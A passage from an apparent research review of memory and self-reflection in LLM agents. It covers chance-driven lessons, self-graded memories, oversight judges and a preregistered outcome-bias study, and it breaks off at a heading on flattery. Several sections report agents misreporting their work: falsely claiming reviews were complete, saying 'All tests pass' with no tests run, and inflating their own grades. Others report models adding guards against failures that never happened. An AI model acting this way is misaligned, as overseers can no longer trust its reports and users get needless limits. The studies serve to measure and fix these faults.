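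In the paper's comparison of benchmarks, the memory was frozen in 82% of the WebShop tasks that needed reflections and 32% of the ALFWorld tasks, both with binary feedback. On HumanEval, where the agent could see which test had failed, it was frozen in only 17% of the problems. More than half of the frozen WebShop reflections described what had happened, such as clicking the wrong item, but not which of the customer's requirements the agent had missed. These results fit the idea that more detailed feedback produces better diagnoses. But the benchmarks also differ in the kind of task and in how many old reflections the agent sees. In the programming tests it saw only one, so it had less text to copy.

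The HotpotQA figures don't belong in this comparison. The paper lists 46% of questions as frozen, with an average repetition rate of 0.059. These figures are inconsistent, because if 46 of 100 questions had rates of 0.5 or more, the average would be at least 0.23. According to the text, 46 is the number of questions the agent never answered correctly, and 0.059 is the chance that a wrong answer became right on the next trial. The paper then compares this 5.9% with 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop as if all three were correction rates, but the latter two are repetition rates, for which higher is worse.

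Better evidence comes from experiments that change only the diagnosis. Deng and colleagues used Trace2Skill, a system that turns records of past attempts into written instructions for later tasks, and replaced the part that analyses failures with their own method. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 percentage points in all four combinations of model and starting instructions, with the largest gain from 63% to 78%. Some of these gains may be due to chance, but the consistent improvement suggests that wrong diagnoses had been making the lessons less useful.

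Ozer and colleagues had several critics, all played by GPT-3.5, debate each failure before a judge wrote the reflection. Accuracy rose from 44% to 47% on HotpotQA and from 76.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval, at about three times the cost. On HumanEval, the version with critics had up to three trials and ordinary Reflexion had two, so the extra trial may explain some of the gain.

All these methods still infer the cause from a finished log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a log alone isn't enough to tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. They want researchers to return the agent to the same point in the task, change one thing in the history it sees, and let it continue. For the office agent, that would mean uploading the original large scan again under a plain name.

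Repeating an attempt under the same conditions is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then had a program with fixed rules continue from each one. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved copies looked identical to the originals but didn't record the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference. Most agents work with websites and services whose randomness they can't control, so a second attempt may succeed for reasons unrelated to the change the agent made.

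## Lessons drawn from chance outcomes

An agent can make the right choice and still fail. Using a tool that works nine times in ten is sensible, but one run in ten will fail. A model that has to explain such a failure may blame the choice of tool and write a lesson against using it. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for judging a decision by its result when the result is irrelevant to how good the decision was.

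*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed that people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. Students read about a physician who went ahead with a heart operation. It would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards thought outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven still showed this bias.

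That experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of it with 692 people and found a larger effect. The gap between the ratings was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. One likely reason is that each person in the new experiment saw only one outcome, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it.

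Outcomes matter when they reveal something new. In an example from Baron and Hershey, someone who doesn't know the share of red cards in a deck can learn about it by drawing cards, but someone who knows the deck is ordinary and puts each card back learns nothing. Similarly, an agent trying a tool for the first time can learn about the tool's success rate from the outcome, while an agent with a log of several hundred runs already knows that rate fairly well.

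### What one failure is worth

Suppose an agent can export a report with tool A or tool B, which cost the same. A succeeded in 270 of 300 logged runs, and B in 180 of 300. The agent chooses A, and A fails.

A before the failure: 270/300 = 90.0%

A after the failure: 270/301 = 89.7%

B: 180/300 = 60.0%

A is still ahead by almost 30 points. A would have to fail 150 times in a row for its success rate to drop to 60%, although anyone would suspect a fault long before that.

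If each run of option A has a 10% chance of failing, an agent has a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure in its first ten runs. If it then writes "A is unreliable, use B" and follows that advice, but B succeeds only about 60% of the time, it will have about 30 fewer successes in every 100 later runs than if it had kept using A.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real tools sometimes go down for hours, so one failure can make the next more likely. Let q be the probability that A is still down when the next run starts. If A succeeds 90% of the time when it is up, its chance of success on that run is 0.9 × (1 − q), which is lower than B's 60% only if q is more than one third. The agent needs a reason to think an outage is that likely to justify switching to B.

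### The preregistered study

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether models write lessons from chance outcomes and then act on them. Nakayashiki preregistered the design and analysis, and used 256 invented worlds. In each, an agent has a recurring job, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that cost the same. A log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool shows a success rate of 80% to 93% for the better one and 50% to 70% for the worse one.

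The test had three steps:

1. A script supplied the trajectory of a previous run. In it, the agent read the log and chose either the better or the worse tool, which then either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, so it was no evidence about the choice.
2. A model read the trajectory and wrote a lesson. It followed ReasoningBank's instructions, which differ for successes and failures.
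3. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. It had to name the tool it would call first in the next run.

The memory item could be the lesson from the reported run, a lesson from the same choice with the opposite outcome, a true but irrelevant note about the job, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers.

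After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they had the lesson from that failure. They did so in 0.4% of cases with the irrelevant note, and also in 0.4% with a lesson from a success. The main measure removes any effect that news of the failure has without a lesson:

effect = (L_f − L_s) − (N_f − N_s)

L is the share of sessions with the lesson from the reported run in which the agent chose the worse tool, and N is the same share for sessions with the irrelevant note. f and s stand for a reported failure and a reported success. The result is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.7 to 12.6.

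The lesson had little effect unless the session's input also reported a failure. When the input reported that the better tool had succeeded, agents with the lesson from the failure chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. An agent could therefore keep a bad lesson for many runs without any visible effect, then abandon the better tool the next time it fails. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the lesson's advice and how much from reading about the failure twice, because no memory item simply repeated the failure as a fact.

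The results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure when they had the lesson, whereas Qwen 3.8 Max chose it in 39.1% of cases. Each model read only its own lessons, so the models that did better may have written better lessons, read them more critically, or both.

Some of the printed lessons show how the mistake happens. In one world, the better backup tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the worse one in 196. After the better tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the other tool in the same run if the first one fails. This is reasonable advice, but in the next session the model applied it to the first choice of a new run and picked the worse tool, while mentioning in its explanation that failures were independent. Grok 4.7 claimed more broadly in one lesson that the historical success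 rate was "a weak tie-break, not a health check". In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly wrote that, given the chosen tool's record there, it should fail about once in eight runs, and that the choice had been sound.

Searching lessons for the worse tool's name wouldn't reliably find the harmful ones. Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from chance failures but never chose it. Grok 4.7 named it in none of its own but chose it 10.5% of the time.

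Models that resist a bare order to use the worse tool can still be misled by their own lessons. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the worse tool 55 percentage points more often when given the order than when given the irrelevant note. Kimi K3 never followed the order, and Grok 4.7 chose the worse tool in only 4 of 1,024 answers. But both chose it in more than 10% of cases when they had their own lesson from a chance failure. A developer who tested these two models only with planted orders would have missed this effect.

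### When a switch is a clear error

In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent. A single failure was therefore no reason to expect another, and switching to the worse tool was a clear error. In the other half, the log contained only the counts, so an agent might reasonably wonder whether the last failure was the start of an outage. Switching in those worlds went against the tools' long-run record but wasn't plainly wrong.

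Most of the effect came from the worlds without the statement, where it was 18.1 percentage points, compared with 4.2 in the worlds with it. The overall figure of 11.6% therefore overstates how often the models made a clear mistake. But sessions with the same log and failure and an irrelevant note almost never switched, so the lesson prompted the switches even where they were defensible. The lesson contained no observation that the session didn't already have, so it gave no new evidence that an outage was likely.

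### Lucky successes

An agent can also choose the worse tool and succeed by luck. Nakayashiki found that lessons from these successes had almost no effect. The models chose the worse tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed signs of an effect, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none without it. In this study, the lessons turned models away from good choices more than they reinforced bad ones, which isn't what one would expect if lessons mainly made the agent look good.

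Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. The instruction for failures is to give a cause and a remedy, which implies that something was wrong with the attempt. After a lucky success, the log still shows the tool's poor record. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

Lucky successes may do more harm when there is no log to check them against. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from WebArena's map site. The agent had to check whether a university in Pittsburgh was within an hour's drive of the airport, but the directions page didn't work. It took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, and multiplied it by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road. It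 answered yes, which was correct, and stored the method as a "robust" fallback.

The estimate was good enough for this question because the university is only about 22 kilometres from the airport in a straight line, but it is a poor substitute for the site's own route when a task asks for an exact travel time. Whether the method entered memory seemed to depend on chance. The earlier it was stored, the more often the agent later retrieved and used it.

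*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a similar problem in a robot that had to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven training successes, the success signal came during a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be in place. The robot's memory included a warning that this timing didn't prove the adjustment had worked, but it also included advice to make such adjustments. The robot then succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests, though that result alone doesn't show that the advice caused the failures.

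### Two changes to the instructions

Nakayashiki also tested two ways of preventing bad lessons. The first was to add a three-sentence note to ReasoningBank's instructions, asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as proof, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second was to replace the separate instructions for success and failure with a single instruction for both, which also allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change.

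The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Irrelevant note | Original instructions | Added note | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
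| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 models | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The single instruction combines neutral wording with permission to leave things as they are, so either one may matter more than the other.

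A more serious limitation is that no tool in the study ever broke or changed. A model that always wrote "nothing needs to change" would have scored perfectly, even though it could never learn that a tool had stopped working. These results therefore can't show whether either change also suppresses useful lessons.

The study covers a single lesson, read once, in a forced choice between two tools that the agent never ran. The practical harm in that setting is small. With the 90% and 60% tools from the earlier example, an average effect of 11.2 points after each failure would cause about one extra failure in 300 runs, if the agent then returned to the better tool. For Qwen 3.8 Max, it would be about one in 100.

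An agent in real use may do worse, since it seldom has a log of several hundred runs to compare with its lesson. It may also retrieve several lessons that repeat the same mistake. Scripted runs can hide problems too. Xu and colleagues found that agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 88% of runs when the researchers had written the earlier task for them and included a checking step, but in only 46% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves.

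### The same tasks in a different order

Chance also affects which lessons an agent writes. A model's output is partly random, and every new lesson can change how the agent handles later tasks, so two runs over the same tasks can leave different memories. Ye and colleagues measured this by running ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory three times each on web tasks. They used GPT-5-mini and gave it the benchmark's verdicts, so the differences between runs didn't come from the model grading its own work.

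On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. On the map tasks, the gap grew from 2.8 to 8.3 points. Across all the sites and both methods, memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. Three runs are too few to measure variation well. The pattern was also weaker with other models, as ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

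The order of the tasks had a clearer effect. Earlier studies had used WebArena's default order, which tends to start with easy tasks. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank did worse than an agent with no memory. The figures are average success rates in percent.

| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank, default order | ReasoningBank, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 and 50.7 (two orders) |
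| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6 | 40.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |

The 1.5-point gain for GPT-5-mini in the default order could be chance, and three further runs didn't settle whether it was. The losses of four to five points in the shuffled orders are harder to dismiss as chance. Perhaps an agent that gets hard tasks first fills its memory with lessons from failures before it has any successes to learn from, but the experiments didn't test this explanation.

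Some of the lessons were useless because the model that wrote them lacked information about how the agent worked. For example, it often recommended using a site's programming interface, although the agent could only use a browser. Ye and colleagues then gave the model the scoring criteria, reports of failed clicks and a clearer prompt. In one shuffled order, this raised the success rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% without memory.

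Some results depend less on order. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark that requires interpreting images, ReasoningBank scored slightly higher in the shuffled orders than in the default one. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 57.5% to 63.8% for its own memory system in four shuffled orders of 600 household tasks. All four rates were higher than those of Reflexion (52.7%) and a ReAct agent (56.2%) in the original order.

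Gains can also recur across repeated runs. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), every learning run produced a memory that beat the starting one on new tasks, by up to 17.4 points. Retesting the unchanged starting memory gave the same score, with an uncertainty of about ±7 points, so the largest gain was well above the noise.

### Failures that never happened

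A lesson can also address a mistake the agent didn't make. In a WebArena task, the agent had to find out how much a customer had spent at a shop on 19 April 2023. It searched all 37 orders, found none from that date and correctly answered "$0.00". The benchmark's checker expected "0" and marked "0.00" as a failure. The model then wrote a lesson about checking other accounts, guest purchases and third-party marketplaces. Ye and colleagues traced the lesson to the faulty checker, but the agent knew only that its answer had been marked wrong. If it follows the lesson, it will waste time looking for purchases that don't exist.

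Sometimes the model invents a failure even without a false verdict. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that improve the program around an agent by adding guards, pieces of code that block or repair the agent's actions. Unlike lessons, guards act automatically, but a model writes both after reading records of past attempts.

The researchers showed five models records of a simple board game in which every move was legal and marked as legal. The models could switch on a guard against violations of a "special rule", although no such violation could occur in these games. When the moves had no noticeable pattern, the models left the guard off in all 60 runs. When one square happened to recur in a few games, they switched it on in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that hadn't happened. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15.

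In these single proposals, the invented failures appeared only under three conditions:

- The pattern resembled a familiar rule of board games, such as a ban on repeating a position. Three other patterns produced no invented failures in 180 runs.
- The input didn't state that the list of rules was complete. Adding one sentence to that effect reduced the count from 15 to 0.
- The instructions described the games as failures to fix. Neutral instructions also reduced the count to 0.

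ReasoningBank's instructions for failed attempts resemble the last condition, since they are written as if there is a fault to explain. The comparison is only suggestive, because Wang and colleagues tested guards in a small artificial game and most of the effect came from one model.

Neutral instructions weren't enough to keep out the needless guard when the models could add guards over several rounds but not remove them. When a program accepted every guard that didn't lower the score, the needless guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and 11 after the fourth. The guard blocked no legal moves, so it didn't lower the score. When the program required each new guard to stop a confirmed violation, it never accepted the needless guard, and the models still added the guards that the games required.

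## Lessons that flatter the agent

The models in *Phantom Guardrails* invented failures, which made an agent's record look worse than it was. Errors can also run the other way. A lesson is self-flattering if its error favours the agent's own record or ability. Such lessons take three main forms, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

- **A failure recorded as a success.** To find one, someone has to compare the agent's verdict with an independent verdict on the same attempt.
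- **Blame shifted to the environment.** The office agent might write that the document site was down that afternoon, when in fact the site rejected a file that was too large. Only someone who knows the real cause can recognise this error.
- **An inflated view of ability.** "I can upload any document to this site" is a claim about many tasks, so the evidence against it is the agent's success rate over many tasks.

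The definition applies whatever caused the error. An agent that puts a contract in the wrong client's folder may record a success because the site displayed "Upload complete". Showing a motive would require much more, such as evidence that the agent had noticed the failure and left it out. A grader that errs at random will also produce some flattering errors, so a claim that agents tend to err in their own favour requires counting errors in both directions.

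### Failures recorded as successes

In ReasoningBank, the model grades its own attempts, so it can mistake failures for successes. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank on WebArena and compared the model's grades with the benchmark's. On the shopping tasks, 52.9% of the attempts that Gemini 3 Flash graded as successes had failed. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 59.5%. ReasoningBank prompts the model to explain why each supposed success worked, so on these tasks more than half of the explanations were about failed attempts.

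The table gives averages over three runs. The number of real successes in the last column follows from the other figures and is approximate.

| Model and site | Tasks | Graded as successes | Of these, had failed | Of those graded as failures, had succeeded | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, shopping | 187 | 96 | 52.9% | 40.7% | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, forum | 106 | 32 | 30.2% | 25.3% | 41 |
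| Gemini 3 Flash, shop administration | 182 | 86 | 42.6% | 40.4% | 88 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shopping | 187 | 67 | 59.5% | 18.4% | 49 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, forum | 106 | 20 | 60.0% | 17.4% | 23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop administration | 182 | 62 | 48.1% | 25.2% | 62 |

The models overcounted their successes only on the shopping site. Their totals were about right on the administration pages, and both models counted slightly too few successes on the forum. The memory stores held many self-flattering lessons, but outside the shopping site, grading errors with no bias toward success would explain them. Gemini's grades on the shopping tasks were right only about 53% of the time, compared with the 72.7% that Ouyang and colleagues measured for their own judge. Some of the supposed failures may also have been correct answers, since WebArena's checker makes mistakes, as it did with "$0.00".

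The grader's limited view is part of the problem. According to Hajimiri and colleagues, the grader reads the agent's reasoning and final answer, and in some configurations a snapshot of the last page, but not the earlier pages. If the agent reports a total for a customer's orders, the grader can't tell whether it opened every page of the order history. A stronger model with the same input would have the same difficulty. Showing the grader every page would take hundreds of thousands of tokens for a ten-step task.

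Other designs also store failures as successes. Agent Workflow Memory is supposed to learn only from successes, but on the shopping tasks about half of its workflow-writing steps followed a failed attempt (49.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and 52.3% with GPT-5.4-mini). A related system, Agent Skill Induction, writes small programs and tests each one in a new attempt at the task before storing it. With GPT-5.4-mini, 72% of the new shopping programs failed as soon as the agent called them. In just over half of those cases, the system kept the broken program because the attempt still passed. That verdict may have been right, since the agent could finish the task with ordinary clicks, but it didn't show that the program worked.

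Hajimiri and colleagues also asked whether the memory was worth the tokens needed to write and read lessons, since an agent could use those tokens on the task itself. They gave an agent without memory 15 steps per task and the agents with memory 10, which made total token use roughly comparable. The table gives average success rates on four WebArena sites, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets.

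| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Agent Workflow Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% (73.6) | 39.3% (82.6) | 39.3% (99.3) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% (90.2) | 24.6% (81.0) | 27.0% (88.5) |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% (95.5) | 37.0% (101.9) | 38.0% (115.0) |

On WorkArena, a set of office tasks, ReasoningBank and the agent without memory tied at 55.6%, whereas ReasoningBank's designers reported gains in every comparison.

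The figures for individual sites don't support blaming the false successes for the lower score with ReasoningBank. Limited to 10 steps, Gemini 3 Flash solved 45.8% of the shopping tasks without memory and 45.5% with ReasoningBank, although most of ReasoningBank's success lessons there were false. The clearest loss was on the forum, from 45.3% to 39.9%, where ReasoningBank's grades were the most accurate. ReasoningBank also ran on different code with different prompts, which may account for some of the gap.

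### Inflated grades and the Echo Gap

A model tends to grade work more generously when it appears as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write fixes for software problems and rate their correctness from 0 to 10, then used tests to find out which fixes worked. When a fix appeared in a new conversation as text from the user, working fixes outscored broken ones in about 99% of possible pairs. When the model rated a fix it had just written, that share fell to between 89% and 92%, mostly because broken fixes got higher ratings. Stating that the model had written the fix made little difference.

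Grading in a fresh session should avoid that effect. But it won't help if the model was wrong about the facts, because the model may believe the same wrong answer when it grades. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this problem in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*. Their agents store each answer with a score and see similar past answers when a new task arrives. These memories are scored answers, not written lessons, so the results apply to a lesson's verdict.

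On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking because they didn't check every model's answers the same way.

They define the "Echo Gap" by two conditions. Let U be 1 for a correct memory and 0 for a wrong one, r the score the agent gave it, b = r − U the inflation, and n the number of times the agent reuses it. Then:

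E[b | U = 0] > 0

Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0

The upper line means that, on average, wrong memories score higher than they deserve. This is a weak condition, because a wrong memory can't score below 0, so even scoring by coin toss would meet it. The lower line, which matters more, means that among the wrong memories, the agent reuses the most overrated ones most often.

Asadolahi and colleagues also calculate how much influence the wrong memories gain. Suppose the chance of retrieving a memory is proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its stored score and a small T means a strong preference for high scores. There are W wrong memories and R correct ones, and all the correct ones score 1. If the grader gives the wrong ones b instead of 0, their share of retrievals grows by the factor

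A = e^(b/T) × (W + R × e^(1/T)) / (W × e^(b/T) + R × e^(1/T))

With 20 wrong memories, 80 correct ones and T = 0.5, the wrong memories make up 3.3% of retrievals if the grader is honest. If the grader scores them 0.5, their share is 8.4%. If it scores them 1, the same as the correct ones, their share is 20%, about six times what it is with an honest grader.

Many systems retrieve memories by similarity alone, so the score doesn't affect retrieval and A is 1. But the agent may still see the score next to the memory and trust the score. If the agent follows a wrong memory marked "correct" three times as often as one marked "wrong", the inflated mark triples that memory's influence. When scores affect both retrieval and trust, the two factors multiply.

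### Judges with the same blind spots

The obvious remedy is to have a better model regrade the memories. Suppose the system moves each stored score a fraction α of the way towards the new judge's score, and the judge's own error is ν. The error that remains is

b′ = (1 − α) × b + α × ν

If the judge makes the same mistake as the agent, ν equals b, so b′ also equals b for any value of α. A judge that is right more often than the agent can therefore still leave the agent's most confident mistakes uncorrected. A useful judge must track the truth, and it must also have what Asadolahi and colleagues call error independence, meaning that its errors don't correlate with the agent's.

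The test used 300 of Claude Haiku's answers to factual questions. Haiku had approved 144 of them, but only 15 of those were correct. Before any correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth. Each judge could lower a stored score but not raise it.

| Judge | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the agent's | Stored scores' correlation with the truth afterwards |
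|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4 helped a little, but far less than the checker with outside evidence. Combining the three models didn't help, because averaging can't remove a mistake they share. Even when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

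The error correlations probably overstate how much the judges share the agent's blind spots, because the formula subtracts the same true value from both scores, which creates some correlation even between unrelated graders. The last column doesn't have this problem, and it also supports the conclusion that the judges share blind spots with the agent. Still, obscure facts are hard for any judge that can't look things up, and a stronger model may do better on work it can check by reasoning.

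### The text-to-SQL test

Asadolahi and colleagues then built a correction called LUCID and tested it on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing a database query in SQL. LUCID doesn't ask a model for an opinion. It flags a stored query on any of three grounds:

- The query crashes, times out or returns different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing, although the question expects an answer.
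- It searches for a name or value that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another memory.

LUCID changes the score of a flagged memory from 1 to 0 but leaves its text unchanged, so the agent can still use it as an example of what not to do. The checks miss many wrong queries, but 90% of the queries they flag are wrong, compared with about 46% of all stored queries. This precision matters more than catching every wrong query. If lowering the score of a wrong memory gains g and lowering the score of a good one loses h, the correction helps on average when the share of flagged memories that are wrong exceeds h / (g + h). If g and h are equal, this threshold is 50%.

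| Agent | First task order | Second task order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The correction added 2.9 points on average, or about 44 questions. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval excludes zero in both orders, though only barely in one (0.2 to 3.6 points). The two memory agents differed only in the stored scores, so this is fairly direct evidence that false successes reduce accuracy.

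The model graded its own work too generously in this experiment. It approved 90% of its correct queries but also 76% of its wrong ones. Its grades implied a success rate of about 84%, but the true rate was 54%, and 42% of the memories it treated as correct were wrong. Even so, the agent with this memory did slightly better than the one without it.

Asadolahi and colleagues also claim, less convincingly, that there is a feedback loop in which bad memories cause new errors, which then become bad memories. The agent failed on 32% of questions when none of the four retrieved memories was a false success, and on 61% when all four were. But it failed about as often without any memory (47.6%) as with self-graded memory (46%). For the loop to explain the difference between 32% and 46%, a clean memory would have had to prevent a third of the failures. Some databases are probably just hard to query,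 so questions about them retrieve earlier mistakes and also fail for the same reasons. The pattern holds within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, but these are too coarse to rule out this explanation.

### Blame on the environment

Few studies have directly tested whether agents blame their environment, and none of those described below examined stored lessons. The closest is *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to explain one's own failures by circumstances and other people's by their character. To look for it in models, the researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failures with no clear cause, such as a timeout that might be due to a slow server or a careless setting. In half of the records an agent worked for a human, and in the other half it carried out another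 agent's plan.

Each model read every record twice. One prompt cast it as the agent and the other as an outside reviewer. Both times it had to blame either the agent or something external. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it blamed the agent.

| Model | Human's task, as agent | Human's task, as reviewer | Other agent's plan, as agent | Other agent's plan, as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
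| GPT-5.1 | 95 | 99 | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 94 | 43 | 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 96 | 37 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 96 | 39 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 80 | 35 | 61 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 92 | 32 | 53 |

Every model was more lenient toward the agent when it played that agent. But when the alternative was to blame a human's instructions, every model still blamed the agent in most cases, and GPT-5.1 did so from both viewpoints in 94 of 100 cases. The cases have no right answer, so the difference could mean that the "agents" were too lenient or that the reviewers were too harsh. The models also hadn't done the work themselves. A prompt told them which role to play, and they may have acted the way people in that role usually do.

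Li and colleagues also used financial and database questions with known causes. A failure counted as external if an earlier step hadn't supplied the necessary evidence. These results show little about spontaneous blame-shifting, because the prompts specified a "defensive" executor and a "critical" observer. But they suggest that models can learn to assign blame more accurately. A small model was trained to write both explanations and reconcile them with the evidence. It then named the right cause in 71.2% of the financial cases, up from 51.2% before training.

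In another experiment, agents judged outcomes they had helped bring about. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, paired 800 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B in a foraging game where larger rewards came with a higher risk of attack. After each round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, agents claimed 0.031 more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones, compared with 0.081 for human players. The bias is real but small, and the experiment tested only one older model, whose agents wrote no lessons.

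Reflections on failure can also find fault where there was none, as in the lessons that followed the mistaken "$0.00" verdict and the chance failures of good tools. In ReasoningBank's shopping memory, Gemini had graded about 37 successes as failures, and each wrong grade led it to explain a fault that may not have existed. The evidence so far doesn't support the idea that agents generally write lessons to excuse themselves.

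### Overclaiming in agents' reports

Evidence on whether agents overrate their ability is also indirect, because none of the studies in this section compared claims about ability in stored lessons with actual success rates. But the SQL agent shows how such a claim could arise. A model that summarised its memory would find an 84% success rate and might reasonably conclude that it was good at SQL.

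The reports that agents write at the end of a task can also put false successes into memory, because a grader or a lesson-writing model often relies on them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, all small enough to fit in the model's context window. A program checked which files the agent had opened, counting a file if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's input.

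Even by this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They falsely claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The share of incomplete reviews in which the agent misled the reader, by a false claim or by silence, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

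Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as a mismatch between the agent's report and its own record, so they don't need to know what the agent intended. They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, but they didn't test this. They chose demanding reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates don't apply to agent work in general.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. On average, the agent's final report mentioned about one action in eleven. These omissions aren't flattering in themselves, because a typical session had 59 actions and any readable summary has to skip most of them. For a lesson, the claims that remain need to be true, but in one session the agent reported "All tests pass" without having run any tests. In another it said it had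 pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no such command.

A model that checked such claims against the logs accepted too many of them. In a sample of 99 claims that simple rules couldn't settle, it accepted 67%, while a human reader accepted 36%. A lesson-writing model that accepts claims as easily would store many that the log doesn't support.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. If this is right, some reports describe what the agent planned to do instead of what it did, and lessons based on them would credit the plan with the result. But part of this pattern comes from how resemblance was measured. When the log contains every planned step in order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so a report can score as closer to the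 plan only if the agent departed from it. The researchers say their results don't show intent.

### Flattery of the user

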